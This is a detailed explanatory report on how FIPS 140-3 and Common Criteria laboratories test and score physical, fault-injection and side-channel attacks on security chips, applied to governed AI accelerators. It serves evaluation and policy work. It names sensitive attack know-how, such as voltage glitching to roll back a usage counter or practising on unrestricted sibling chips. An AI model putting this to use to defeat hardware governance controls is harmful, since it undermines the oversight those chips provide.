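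The list contains none of the lasers, probing stations or focused ion beams found in smartcard laboratories. It only gives examples, and a laboratory may choose its own tools if they meet the minimum in its accreditation handbook. But testers may not use personal equipment or photograph a module with their own phones, and a separate accredited laboratory must calibrate any instrument used to measure against a set criterion. NIST issued a newer edition of the manual, version 2.5, in October 2025, and anyone commissioning a test should check the list there.

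The list includes a rotary tool, although the Level 3 coating test excludes drilling and grinding. The manual does not assign tools to tests, but a tester can use the tool at Level 4, where a multi-chip module must detect cutting, drilling, milling and grinding. A tester can also use it to cut open a spare sample and see how the vendor built it. The tool's presence on the list is therefore not evidence that a Level 3 module withstood it.

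### Level 4

Level 4 offers the strongest physical protection in the standard, but what that protection consists of depends on the form of the module.

A multi-chip module needs a tamper-detecting envelope around its parts. A common design is a mesh made of a fine, winding conductor printed on a flexible sheet and sealed in resin. A monitoring circuit checks the conductor continuously. If someone cuts, drills, grinds, burns or dissolves the envelope far enough to reach the secrets, the circuit must erase them immediately. The circuit has to work whenever the module holds secrets, so a module that stores keys while unplugged needs a battery.

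To test the envelope, the laboratory has to breach it and check whether the secrets are gone. Each breach the envelope detects may ruin a sample. The result also depends on where the tester drills, because an attacker can get in through the weakest seam. FIPS laboratories have worked with this problem for decades, and NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002) had a section on testing Level 4 envelopes for embedded and standalone modules.

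A single chip can reach Level 4 without an envelope, but it needs a hard, opaque coating that resists removal. Peeling or prying off the coating, or dissolving it with a solvent, must be very likely to damage the chip seriously. The coating does not have to contain a sensor or trigger any response. An attacker who gets through it, perhaps by grinding a small window instead of removing the whole layer, might therefore face no further barrier under the coating requirement. A Level 4 certificate for a single chip therefore does not guarantee that the chip will detect being opened.

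Both forms of module must also protect against fault injection. The standard makes this a separate requirement because the sensors that detect extreme voltage may miss a pulse lasting a few billionths of a second. The vendor must document its countermeasures and how it measures their effectiveness, but the standard sets no common minimum, such as a number of voltage pulses or a range of laser energies that every module must survive. Two Level 4 modules could therefore have undergone very different fault tests, so anyone relying on this protection needs the details of the test as well as the level.

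At Level 4, the module's only required response is to erase unprotected secrets. The standard does not require it to disable the hardware permanently, which a governed AI chip may need to do.

### Side-channel testing is not yet mandatory

FIPS 140-3 has a separate area called non-invasive security, which covers side-channel attacks. No side-channel test is mandatory yet, so a new Level 3 module has not necessarily passed one. Summaries of the standard can easily give the opposite impression. According to atsec, the standard adds tests of countermeasures at Levels 3 and 4, and Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security company, says it introduces such tests at the higher levels.

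ISO/IEC 19790 leaves the approved test methods and pass marks to its Annex F, which national authorities may replace. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (SP 800-140F; Schaffer, 2020) replaced the annex for the US and Canadian programme but did not define a metric that modules must meet. NIST published a draft revision in August 2021, and its web page *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, updated in November 2025, still listed the revision as a draft. The log of guidance changes shows no new side-channel requirement in the following year.

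Until NIST approves a metric, a vendor can describe its side-channel countermeasures under another area of the standard, "mitigation of other attacks". At Levels 1 to 3, the vendor only has to list the attacks the module is designed to resist. At Level 4, the vendor must also describe the countermeasures and how to test them. NIST makes accreditation for non-invasive testing optional, so a laboratory can test Level 4 modules without it.

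The likely future method is ISO/IEC 17825. In *WiP*, a paper on applying side-channel tests to newer encryption methods, Saarinen expected FIPS 140-3 to use it at Levels 3 and 4. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 17825:2024* (2024), the standard covers timing analysis and simple and differential power analysis. Simple power analysis looks for secrets in individual recordings of power use, while differential power analysis compares many recordings statistically. The standard is meant to provide repeatable tests at moderate cost.

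Its central idea is to look for leakage without carrying out a full attack. In a typical test, the laboratory has the module encrypt one fixed message many times and random messages many times, and records the power use. If the average power differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the power use depends on the data. The usual measure is Welch's t-statistic:

t = (A − B) / √(a²/n + b²/m)

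Here A and B are the average power readings of the two groups at one moment in the encryption, a and b are the standard deviations (the typical noise), and n and m are the numbers of recordings. Testers commonly treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak.

The more recordings a laboratory takes, the smaller the leak it can find. If both groups are the same size and equally noisy, the expected result reaches 4.5 when each group has about 40.5 × (noise ÷ difference)² recordings. A difference of 5% of the noise therefore needs 16,200 recordings per group, or 32,400 in total, and a difference of 1% of the noise needs 810,000 in total. At the pace of Lomne's worked example, 10,000 recordings in three hours, the 5% test would take about ten hours and the 1% test about ten days.

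A laboratory that stopped after 100,000 recordings would probably find the larger leak and miss the smaller one, but a chip's owner could keep recording for months. The test can also fail a chip over a leak that would not let an attacker recover a key. A pass under ISO/IEC 17825 would still be much better evidence than FIPS 140-3 certificates now provide, if the buyer knows how many recordings the laboratory made.

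### How the stricter drafts lost their force

NIST's first draft of FIPS 140-3, in 2007, added a fifth security level and requirements to resist simple and differential power analysis. The second draft, in 2009, returned to four levels.

Neither draft became the standard. According to atsec's blog post *FIPS 140-2 and ISO standards*, ISO decided in 2008 to revise ISO/IEC 19790 and hoped to publish the revision close to the final FIPS 140-3. NIST struggled with a large number of comments, and ISO published its revision in August 2012 without waiting for NIST. NIST later adopted the ISO text instead of completing its own.

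The final standard does not include the fifth level. The side-channel requirements remain in the ISO text, but they depend on the annex for which NIST has not approved a metric, so a vendor can still obtain a Level 4 certificate without a side-channel test almost twenty years after the first draft.

The next revision could change that. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, adds ISO/IEC 17825 to Annex F. It also adds an annex on secure development and manufacturing, which is relevant to the risk of backdoors inserted at the factory.

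The CMVP has not switched to this edition. In November 2025, NIST's standards page still specified the 2012 edition of the requirements and the 2017 edition of the tests, and the guidance log up to November 2026 contains no announcement of a change. Carolyn French identified parts of the new edition that will need further CMVP guidance in a talk at an industry conference, according to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025). Even after adopting the new edition, the CMVP could again replace Annex F with its own version.

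### Is it only a checklist?

Critics call conformance testing a checklist exercise, in which a module passes because a tester completed the prescribed steps. NIST (2025) lends this some support in a status report on automating the CMVP, where it describes the programme as validating "third-party assertions" that modules meet the requirements.

Anyone who believes that the CMVP validated a module wrongly can submit a signed request for review, but NIST requires the request to identify the specific assertions involved. The CMVP first asks the laboratory that tested the module to respond. A researcher who drilled through a Level 3 coating would have shown that the module is vulnerable, but not that it failed the Level 3 coating test, so the researcher would have no obvious ground for complaint.

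Fixed tests give vendors a known target and buyers comparable results. NIST says the ISO methods aim for a high degree of objectivity and for consistency between laboratories. Small laboratories can also afford most of the tools, which keeps prices down and gives vendors a choice of laboratories.

These advantages are weaker for physical tests than for tests of software or algorithms. An algorithm test has one correct answer, but the result of a physical test can depend on how the tester applies "moderate force" and which "creative ways" the tester thinks of. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of the automation project, leaves physical security tests out of scope because of their nature. Other methods also rely on unwritten practice. NIST's *Table 4*, a list of permitted test methods from the same project, acknowledges that there is no clear interpretation of when and how testers should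 use a debugger, and that much of the knowledge comes from the laboratories' experience.

Interpretations of the requirements also change. atsec reports that the CMVP no longer accepts an earlier certificate as a reason for failing to meet its current expectations. This is good for security, but it means two certificates at the same level may reflect different readings of the same requirement.

The criticism that FIPS testing is a checklist is therefore only partly fair, because the seal test requires ingenuity and the Level 4 envelope test involves a real attempt to break in. For a governed AI chip, the more serious problem is that the tests limit what the attacker may do. A fixed test could allow drilling, specify a million voltage pulses and require a laser scan of the whole chip, and different laboratories could still repeat it. It would cost more, and fewer laboratories could do it.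 It would also fall behind as attackers invented new methods, which is the main reason to let evaluators devise their own attacks.

### How to read a FIPS certificate

If a vendor advertises an accelerator as "FIPS 140-3 Level 3", the first step is to find its certificate in the CMVP's online database and check that it is active, rather than revoked or historical. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates should now be historical. The hardware and firmware versions on the certificate must match the product on offer, because the CMVP validates specific versions.

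"Level 3" normally refers to a module's overall level, which is the lowest level it achieved in any applicable area. A module with Level 4 physical security and Level 3 authentication is Level 3 overall. The certificate lists the areas whose level differs from the overall one. It also links to the security policy, a public document that gives the level for every area. A buyer concerned about physical attack should look there for the physical security level and check whether the entry for non-invasive security is "not applicable".

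The same distinction affects any count of Level 4 products. The database's advanced search can filter active FIPS 140-3 certificates by overall level, but the search fields NIST lists do not include physical security level. Counting certificates with an overall level of 4 would miss modules that meet the Level 4 physical requirements but have a lower level in another area.

The security policy also describes the boundary and the module's form. For the accelerator in this example, it might show that the certificate covers only a small encryption block, or only a separate security chip on the same board. It should list any excluded components, which are parts inside the boundary that the vendor has justified exempting from the requirements. If the usage counter or the circuit that stops the accelerator is outside the boundary or excluded, the certificate provides no evidence about it.

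The module description on the certificate is a less reliable guide. atsec reports that vendors used to have some freedom to mention untested platforms or describe a broader product there, and that the CMVP has begun asking them to describe only the module. Some certificates also link to a list of products that contain the module, but the vendor maintains that list and the CMVP does not endorse it.

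Finally, the caveats state the conditions under which the certificate applies. A typical one requires the operator to install the tamper-evident seals as the security policy describes. This is reasonable when the operator wants the protection, but the owner of a governed AI chip could end up applying and inspecting the seals meant to reveal the owner's own tampering. A buyer should look for seals that the manufacturer applies before delivery and that someone independent of the owner inspects.

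## How a smartcard laboratory attacks a chip

Suppose a chip maker has designed a security chip to hold an AI accelerator's identity key and usage counter, and wants a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5. The chip maker has to give a smartcard laboratory the chip's design files and samples. The laboratory's evaluators search the design for weaknesses, choose attacks that suit those weaknesses, and try them on the samples. A chip meant for bank cards would go through the same procedure.

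### From the security target to the decision

The developer starts with the security target. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), which European certification bodies share, requires every party to approve the security target and the certification body to approve the scope before the evaluation begins. Developers can build the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of security requirements for one class of product. A profile written for smartcard chips covers secret keys but may not mention a usage counter, in which case the developer of this chip would have to add the counter to the security target.

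The sponsor, often the developer, pays for the evaluation and finds a laboratory by tender or direct contact. An independent customer can also be the sponsor, so a government could sponsor the evaluation of a chip it intends to rely on. The developer then gives the laboratory samples of the chip, design documents, source code and the results of its own tests. Evaluators also visit the sites where the chip is developed and made, because a stolen design would make the chip easier to attack.

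The evaluators start planning the tests with all the attacks they know of that might work on such a chip. They remove an attack if they judge the chip's countermeasures adequate, but keep it if they have any doubt. They need the certification body's agreement to leave out a well-known attack. They also add attacks that the design suggests. For example, if the software makes only one check before it releases critical information, they might add an attack that uses a disturbance they know can reverse the check's result.

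According to Herbst's lecture at Graz University of Technology, *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*, the laboratory brings a draft plan to a kick-off meeting with the certification body, agrees on a first version and updates it as testing proceeds. An AVA_VAN.5 evaluation includes some prescribed tests as well as attacks that the evaluators devise. Germany's certification body, for instance, sets minimum requirements for testing the side-channel resistance of several encryption methods.

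The evaluators score every attack that succeeds. The chip fails if the specified attacker could have carried out any of these attacks, and the evaluators report the others as residual vulnerabilities. With the certification body's consent, they can also skip an attack that would clearly score above the threshold, and they record it as residual too. The certification body then reviews the report and decides whether to certify the chip.

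According to Herbst, a developer whose chip fails can change the chip, claim less security, or change the user guidance to make an optional countermeasure compulsory. As in the FIPS programme, the certificate does not show how many attempts the developer needed.

### Why evaluators see the design

In white-box testing, the evaluator has the chip's design data, while in black-box testing the evaluator has only the information and samples that any customer could get. Lomne says that evaluators generally use the design data to save time, and estimates that an invasive attack can take several months or even years without the chip's layout.

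The time needed to find a smartcard's undocumented commands depends heavily on the card's design. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rulebook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that a typical smartcard protocol allows 65,536 basic commands. At 1,000 commands a second, an evaluator could try them all in about a minute. But a card may respond only if several further values are also correct, which raises the number of combinations to about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all at the same speed would take 35 years, whereas an evaluator with the source code can read which commands exist.

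According to the Joint Interpretation Library, AVA_VAN.5 testing is more than black-box testing with extra time, because knowledge of the design can lead evaluators to a very different attack. Testing with that knowledge also suits a governed AI chip, since a state that wants to defeat the chip may steal its design. Some design data is so sensitive that evaluators usually have to review it on the developer's premises.

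### What evaluators try to learn from each attack

ENISA's rulebook describes the main families of attack in general terms. Evaluators must consider every family but need not carry out every attack, and ENISA encourages evaluators to look for new attacks.

To test for physical manipulation and probing, evaluators check whether someone who opens the chip could read its internal signals, force them to chosen values or read its memory directly. They also check whether cutting one connection would disable a protection and make an easier attack possible. These attacks often work regardless of the software, so a software update may not fix a chip that is vulnerable to them.

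**Defeating sensors.** A security chip may have sensors that detect unusual voltage, clock frequency, temperature or light. Evaluators look for ways to disconnect a sensor or change its behaviour, and for conditions or times that it doesn't monitor. For example, a voltage sensor that takes a reading only occasionally could miss a short pulse.

**Fault injection.** Causing an error is fairly easy, but most errors are useless to an attacker, so evaluators look for ones that change a security decision or reveal a key. An attack that works once in 100 attempts may be enough if the attacker can keep trying. ENISA warns that disturbing a counter while it is being updated can let an attacker return it to an earlier value, unless the chip can detect this. The owner of a governed AI chip could use such a weakness to recover a computing allowance they had already used.

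**Side channels.** Lomne describes a three-step method. Evaluators first look for leakage while they know the secret. If they find some, they switch on the available countermeasures and measure again. If the leak remains, they try to recover the key. This last step goes further than the leakage test in ISO/IEC 17825. ENISA expects evaluators to consider attacks in which they train a machine-learning model on a chip with a known key and use it against another chip. Such attacks can defeat countermeasures that withstand older statistical methods. Evaluators also measure electromagnetic emission close to the chip, because it can reveal data that power measurements do not.

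**Test features.** Manufacturers need special functions to test chips in the factory. Evaluators check whether an attacker could turn these functions back on and use them to read the memory or reset the counter that limits failed attempts.

**Random-number generators.** Many countermeasures use random numbers to hide what the chip is doing, so an attacker who can predict or fix those numbers may defeat several protections at once. Evaluators also consider whether two chips could produce the same sequence, which a chip cannot detect by testing only its own output.

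**Software.** Evaluators send unexpected, malformed and badly timed commands, and check the source code for mistakes. The developer must correct every error the evaluators find before the chip can pass.

Evaluators also have to assess combinations of these attacks. In ENISA's example, an attacker uses power measurements to decide when to inject a fault.

### Equipment and skill

ENISA divides equipment into three classes, mainly by purchase price.

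| Class | Price | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | Voltage-pulse equipment, basic oscilloscope, simple microscope |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | Probe station, high-end laser workstation, etching tools, basic electron microscope or focused ion beam |
| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end electron microscope or focused ion beam, workstation for reconstructing a chip's circuits |

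Voltage-pulse equipment is in the cheapest class, so expensive equipment is not always an obstacle to a fault attack.

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) requires a laboratory that evaluates chips to have unlimited access to the necessary tools and to own most of them. Its evaluators must be able to operate standard and specialised equipment themselves. They may rely on trained operators for bespoke machines, but must direct the work and understand what the machine can do. ENISA explains that the operator may expect to use the machine differently. For example, someone who normally uses an ion beam to find manufacturing defects would not usually try to disable a sensor without triggering an alarm. CCDB's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2013), an earlier international version of these rules, required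 the evaluator to be present whenever a laboratory hired such a machine.

Smartcard evaluators must understand semiconductor physics, follow circuit diagrams down to individual transistors, and read source code and the low-level instructions produced from it. They also need cryptography, probability theory and practical skills such as opening a package without destroying the chip. According to CCDB, learning all this takes "years of relevant experience" and can't be done in a short course. Smartcard evaluators must also be able to invent attacks, whereas the written exam for FIPS testers covers knowledge of a standard.

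A laboratory that meets these requirements may still be unable to test an AI accelerator. CCDB's rules require microscopes that suit the technology under test, and Lomne reported in 2016 that the most recent smartcard chips had features of 40 to 45 nanometres. Leading accelerators have much finer features, so a sponsor would need to confirm that the laboratory's machines can work at that scale.

### How three months of testing can cover a new chip

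ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, which could mean two evaluators working six weeks each. This excludes the vulnerability analysis that comes first. A simple chip may need less time and a complex one more, but the laboratory must justify any departure from the guideline to the certification body.

Evaluators save time by demonstrating part of an attack and estimating the rest. Suppose they recover 12 of the 16 bytes of an encryption key. A computer testing 10 million keys a second could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion remaining possibilities in about seven minutes, so the evaluators can reasonably treat the whole key as lost. If they recovered only six bytes, the same search would take billions of years, and they would have to show how an attacker could obtain more of the key.

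The partial result has to be useful to an attacker. A presentation on the Common Criteria portal gives the example of an injected fault, where the evaluator must show that the error can be exploited, perhaps by opening a previously inaccessible file. ENISA requires estimates for long attacks to be based on measurements or analysis that show how the time grows, rather than on intuition or a lucky success.

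Open samples also save time. These test chips can run the evaluators' own software and may let them switch off protections in the firmware. The developer is not allowed to change the hardware, because the results might then not apply to the real chip. ENISA describes how open samples help with laser attacks, in which evaluators have to vary the position, timing, energy and other settings of the light. A finished chip may disable itself when it detects an attack, so searching for the right settings could destroy many samples. On an open sample, evaluators can find weak spots without that risk and then attack the finished chip at those places. In a worked example from Lomne, the evaluators spend two weeks searching on open samples and one week on the real product.

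A related kind of sample contains a secret that the evaluators know or have chosen. They can stop after recovering part of it, check that part, and estimate how long recovering the rest would take.

Testing with open samples could make a chip look weaker than it is, so evaluators must also work out how an attacker without them would proceed, and the score takes this into account. ENISA says laboratories should request open samples only for a particular attack, and the developer and certification body have to agree.

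The developer must also consider whether an attacker could use another product as a substitute. ENISA calls a product with similar features but fewer protections a "sibling product". If a company sold a governed accelerator alongside an unrestricted version with the same security block, an owner might practise attacks on the unrestricted one.

### Building on a certified chip

Few buyers use a security chip without software. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates a product built on a certified component and reuses the results of the component's evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library recommends evaluating the chip first, then the operating system on that chip, then the application. For each new layer, the evaluators receive a special report on the layer below with the information they need to reuse its results.

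ENISA suggests one to three person-months of testing for a composite product. Document reviews and site visits make the whole evaluation longer. The Joint Interpretation Library describes six months as achievable for software on an already certified chip, if the developer knows the process and the evaluators know the type of application. Its schedule also assumes that every document arrives on time, nobody finds a critical problem and the laboratory always has enough staff, so a first evaluation will probably take longer.

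Composite evaluators do not normally repeat the most expensive invasive attacks, because new software does not affect the chip's resistance to them. They do repeat some side-channel and fault tests, because a product built on a certified chip can still be insecure. ENISA explains that most chips have some remaining leakage or sensitivity to faults, which an attacker could exploit if the software did not add its own countermeasures.

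The evaluators also have to consider chip functions that the chip's security target did not cover. Suppose an accelerator maker buys a chip certified for storing keys and uses one of its ordinary memory areas as a usage counter. The chip's certificate may provide no evidence that the counter resists tampering, so the evaluators would have to test it in the composite evaluation.

### Who keeps the list of attacks current

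The general Common Criteria method is not detailed enough to ensure that two laboratories try equally advanced attacks. The evaluator Tony Boswell says in an abstract for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* that the method provides a common structure for all IT products but is less helpful for getting consistent results between laboratories and over time. The group that wrote the smartcard rating table therefore added more technical detail.

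That group is now the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. Eurosmart, the smartcard industry's trade association, runs this industry-led group, according to its page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*. The group's experts come from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users, and its director works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Lomne says that JHAS has strict membership rules, and that it publishes its scoring rules but keeps its detailed list of attack methods confidential.

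Other groups work in a similar way, including one at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). Each member organisation may send at most two people, who need suitable expertise and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Secrecy lets developers and laboratories discuss weaknesses in products already on sale without giving criminals instructions, and a company is more likely to share a new attack if competitors cannot publicise it. But outsiders cannot check whether the list includes a particular attack or how quickly JHAS adds new ones. A government preparing to rely on a governed AI chip would have to ask a certification body or find a way to join the discussion. Outsiders also cannot see whether chip makers, who help to write the rules for their own products, have delayed an inconvenient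 addition. Certification bodies and competing companies also take part, which makes such a delay harder but does not rule it out.

The public rules change more slowly than the attacks. ENISA's February 2025 rulebook carries a notice that the European Commission had yet to adopt it. ENISA last updated the document's web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), in December 2025, and a sponsor should confirm there which version applies. In *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)* (2024), Eurosmart asks for a more agile way of updating such documents. Eurosmart (2025) also wants the rules to stay fixed once an evaluation has begun, because laboratories would otherwise have to repeat work. Fixed rules make costs predictable, but a new certificate may then rest on rules that were already out of date when the laboratory finished.

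### Limited time, uneven skill and disputed scores

An owner can work on a chip for much longer than a laboratory can. Ten people working for five years would spend 600 person-months, or 200 times ENISA's guideline for a new chip. To compensate, evaluators have the design, open samples and years of experience, and they score the time an attacker would need instead of the time they spent themselves. This works well when the effort needed for a known attack grows predictably, for example with the number of power measurements, but less well for an attack that nobody at the laboratory has thought of, because the evaluators have nothing to extrapolate from. A pass at AVA_VAN.5 is therefore better evidence about a chip's resistance to known attacks than about an owner's chances of inventing a new one.

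The result also depends on the evaluators. Two experienced evaluators might notice different weaknesses in the same circuit, even if they worked from the same list of attacks. The minimum requirements for laboratories, the certification body's approval of the test plan and the comparisons within JHAS all reduce this difference. Lomne adds that the European countries in the SOG-IS recognition agreement periodically audited one another's certification bodies for technical skill as well as procedure. Even so, buyers do not normally see the detailed evaluation reports, which CCDB called the "ultimate measure" of a laboratory's performance.

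Developers can challenge a score before certification, which can expose a mistake. If the developer and the laboratory cannot agree, the certification body decides, which limits the influence the developer has as the laboratory's paying customer. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory must do more testing. ENISA requires the laboratory to count that work separately, so a dispute cannot use up the time planned for other attacks.

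These rules protect the evaluation from simple pressure, but the developer usually has a commercial reason to argue that an attack is harder than the laboratory thinks. The people who rely on the chip have no formal role in that discussion unless they sponsor the evaluation. For a governed AI chip, the government could reduce this imbalance by sponsoring the evaluation or insisting on access to the full report.

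### How to read a Common Criteria certificate

A recent German certificate shows what to look for. Number BSI-DSZ-CC-1252-2025, whose details appear in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, covers a security chip from Infineon.

The target of evaluation in this certificate consists of four chip variants, two firmware versions, an optional cryptographic library and the user guidance. A chip that runs any other firmware is not the certified product, even if the manufacturer sells it under the same name.

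The target may also be a small part of a larger chip. Herbst gives the example of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone processor with a certified security block. The evaluators tested that block against side-channel attacks and fault injection at AVA_VAN.5, but their test plan excluded the rest of the processor, including its AI functions.

The certificate then states whether the product conforms to a protection profile. The Infineon chip does, with product-specific additions. A profile makes products easier to compare because every conforming product must meet at least the same requirements. To find the assets, threats and assumptions, the reader still needs the security target, which developers often publish in a shortened version.

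A certificate may not display the level of attack resistance prominently. The Infineon certificate gives the level as EAL6 with additions, and the reader has to know that EAL6 includes AVA_VAN.5. According to Lomne, the worldwide Common Criteria agreement recognises vulnerability analysis only up to AVA_VAN.2, while SOG-IS recognised smartcard results up to AVA_VAN.5. A US agency would therefore have to decide for itself whether to rely on a European AVA_VAN.5 result.

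The user guidance contains conditions that the product must meet to remain secure. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a summary of a draft European standard, describes guidance for certified platforms as covering everything outside the platform that could affect the security of its assets. The guidance might require the software to repeat an important check or turn on a countermeasure. An accelerator maker can follow such instructions before delivery, but a hostile owner may ignore any that apply afterwards.

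The Infineon certificate is valid until July 31, 2030, but the chip may become less resistant to attack before then. Eurosmart (2022) calls this problem "security erosion" in its discussion of identity documents. A buyer should ask when evaluators last attacked the chip and whether they have reassessed it since.

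## How an attack is scored

To score a successful attack, evaluators in a smartcard laboratory estimate what someone outside the laboratory would need to repeat it, then convert the estimate into points using ENISA's rulebook for smartcards and similar devices. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of that rulebook binding for certifications that began on or after December 29, 2025. Devices with protective enclosures have a separate rulebook.

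### Finding an attack and repeating it

Identification means finding an attack and demonstrating it, and it ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means using the script to repeat the attack on another chip of the same type. For a voltage pulse, the script would include the exact time to send the pulse, so the second attacker skips the search that may have taken the first attacker weeks.

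ENISA assumes the first attacker shares everything with the second, which it describes as the worst case because rival criminal groups might keep their methods to themselves. The assumption fits a governed AI chip, whose attackers can reuse a script or pass it on.

The general Common Criteria method uses a single set of points for both phases. ENISA scores the phases separately because people who rely on smartcards need to know how much easier an attack becomes once someone publishes the script online. Evaluators then add the two subtotals, because an attacker starting from nothing has to complete both phases.

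### The points

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public information | 0 | 0 |
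| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
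| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

**Expertise.** A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings. An expert can devise a new attack or adapt a complex one. Anyone who can operate a focused ion beam counts as an expert, even if the attack is well known. "Multiple experts" means people from clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

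**Knowledge** points depend on how well the developer protects information about the chip. Restricted information is shared with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays with particular teams, and only a few individuals can see critical+ information. A published design earns no points. This affects flexHEG, because Ansari reports that its designers recommend open-source security designs for the guarantee processor. Outsiders can check an open design for mistakes, but the chip's points then have to come from other factors.

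**Samples.** The general method has a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. ENISA replaces it with the number of chips the attack uses up, because it assumes that attackers own the chip and can take as long as they like. That assumption also holds for the owner of a governed AI chip.

**Open samples.** If the evaluators used open samples, they score the attack both as they performed it, including points for obtaining the samples, and as an attacker without them would have to perform it. The lower total normally counts. If the developer protects its open samples at the critical level but also sells an unrestricted accelerator that would serve the same purpose, the points for obtaining them fall from 9 to 2, or to 0 if attackers generally know about the substitute.

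The lowest-scoring attack that the evaluators find determines the chip's rating.

| Lowest score | The chip resists attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

A pass at AVA_VAN.5 therefore means that no attack the evaluators found scores below 31.

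### Three illustrations

The three attacks in this table are invented. In A, the attacker opens the chip, rewires it with an ion beam and reads a key that is unique to that chip. In B, the attacker does the same work, but every chip of that type holds the same secret. In C, the attacker uses cheap equipment to send a voltage pulse that makes the chip skip a check.

| | A: key unique to each chip | B: secret shared by all chips | C: voltage pulse |
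|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | | |
| Time | Over one month: 5 | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 2 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Multiple experts: 7 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive: 4 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 30: 1 | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 5 | Standard: 1 |
| *Subtotal* | *22* | *22* | *5* |
| **Exploitation** | | | |
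| Time | Under one month: 6 | 0 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 4 | 0 | Proficient: 2 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 6 | 0 | Standard: 2 |
| *Subtotal* | *16* | *0* | *7* |
| **Total** | **38** | **22** | **12** |
| **AVA_VAN.5** | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In Illustration A, the attack works but the chip passes. With the script, the next attacker knows where to cut, which saves time and removes the need for design data. That attacker still needs an ion beam, someone who can operate it and up to a month for each chip. The evaluators record the attack as a residual vulnerability.

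The margin of 7 points may not last. Once a certification body decides that a technique is established, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. If A lost all 12 of its identification points for time and expertise, the total would fall to 26 and the chip would fail. In practice, A would keep some of those points because an attacker would still have to adapt the technique to this chip.

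**Illustration B.** ENISA generally gives no exploitation points if the first attack reveals a master key shared by all the chips, because the script can include the key. Giving each chip its own key therefore adds 16 points here, which is enough to change the result from a fail to a pass.

ENISA also notes that an attack with bespoke equipment "should lead to a moderate attack potential as a minimum". This could mean that B's score rises from 22 to 25, the bottom of the moderate band. But each band describes the attacker a chip withstands, and a chip that withstands only enhanced-basic attackers can be broken by a moderate one, so B may already satisfy the note at 22. The chip fails AVA_VAN.5 on either reading. At AVA_VAN.4 it would pass with 25 and fail with 22, so a sponsor aiming for that level should ask the certification body how it applies the note.

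**Illustration C.** With 12 points, the chip does not resist even a basic attacker. The real score could be lower. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection*, a study of attacks on a security chip, reports that attackers can find some weaknesses within a week and then exploit them in a few minutes with voltage or electromagnetic pulses. Exploitation in under an hour earns no points for time, which would reduce the total to 9.

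Real scores often fall between these extremes. Thiebeauld (2015) scores an example attack that extracts an encryption key from a security chip by statistical side-channel analysis. Identification accounts for 17 points and exploitation for 9. The total of 26 is too low for AVA_VAN.5. Six of those points are for critical knowledge of the chip. If the design were public and nothing else changed, the total would be 20.

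### What the package adds

If a developer claims the chip's package as part of its protection, evaluators add points for the difficulty of getting through it. ENISA works through the example of a laser attack on a vulnerable chip.

| Package | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip or simple package | 8 | 10 | 18 | Basic |
| Second package stacked on top, with resin between | 9 | 12 | 21 | Enhanced-basic |
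| Second chip glued on top, with fast connections that the attacker must restore | 10 | 14 | 24 | Enhanced-basic |

The hardest package adds only 6 points. An AI accelerator's complex package could add a similar number, but a chip otherwise vulnerable to this laser attack would still be 7 points short of passing AVA_VAN.5.

### When an attack counts as impractical

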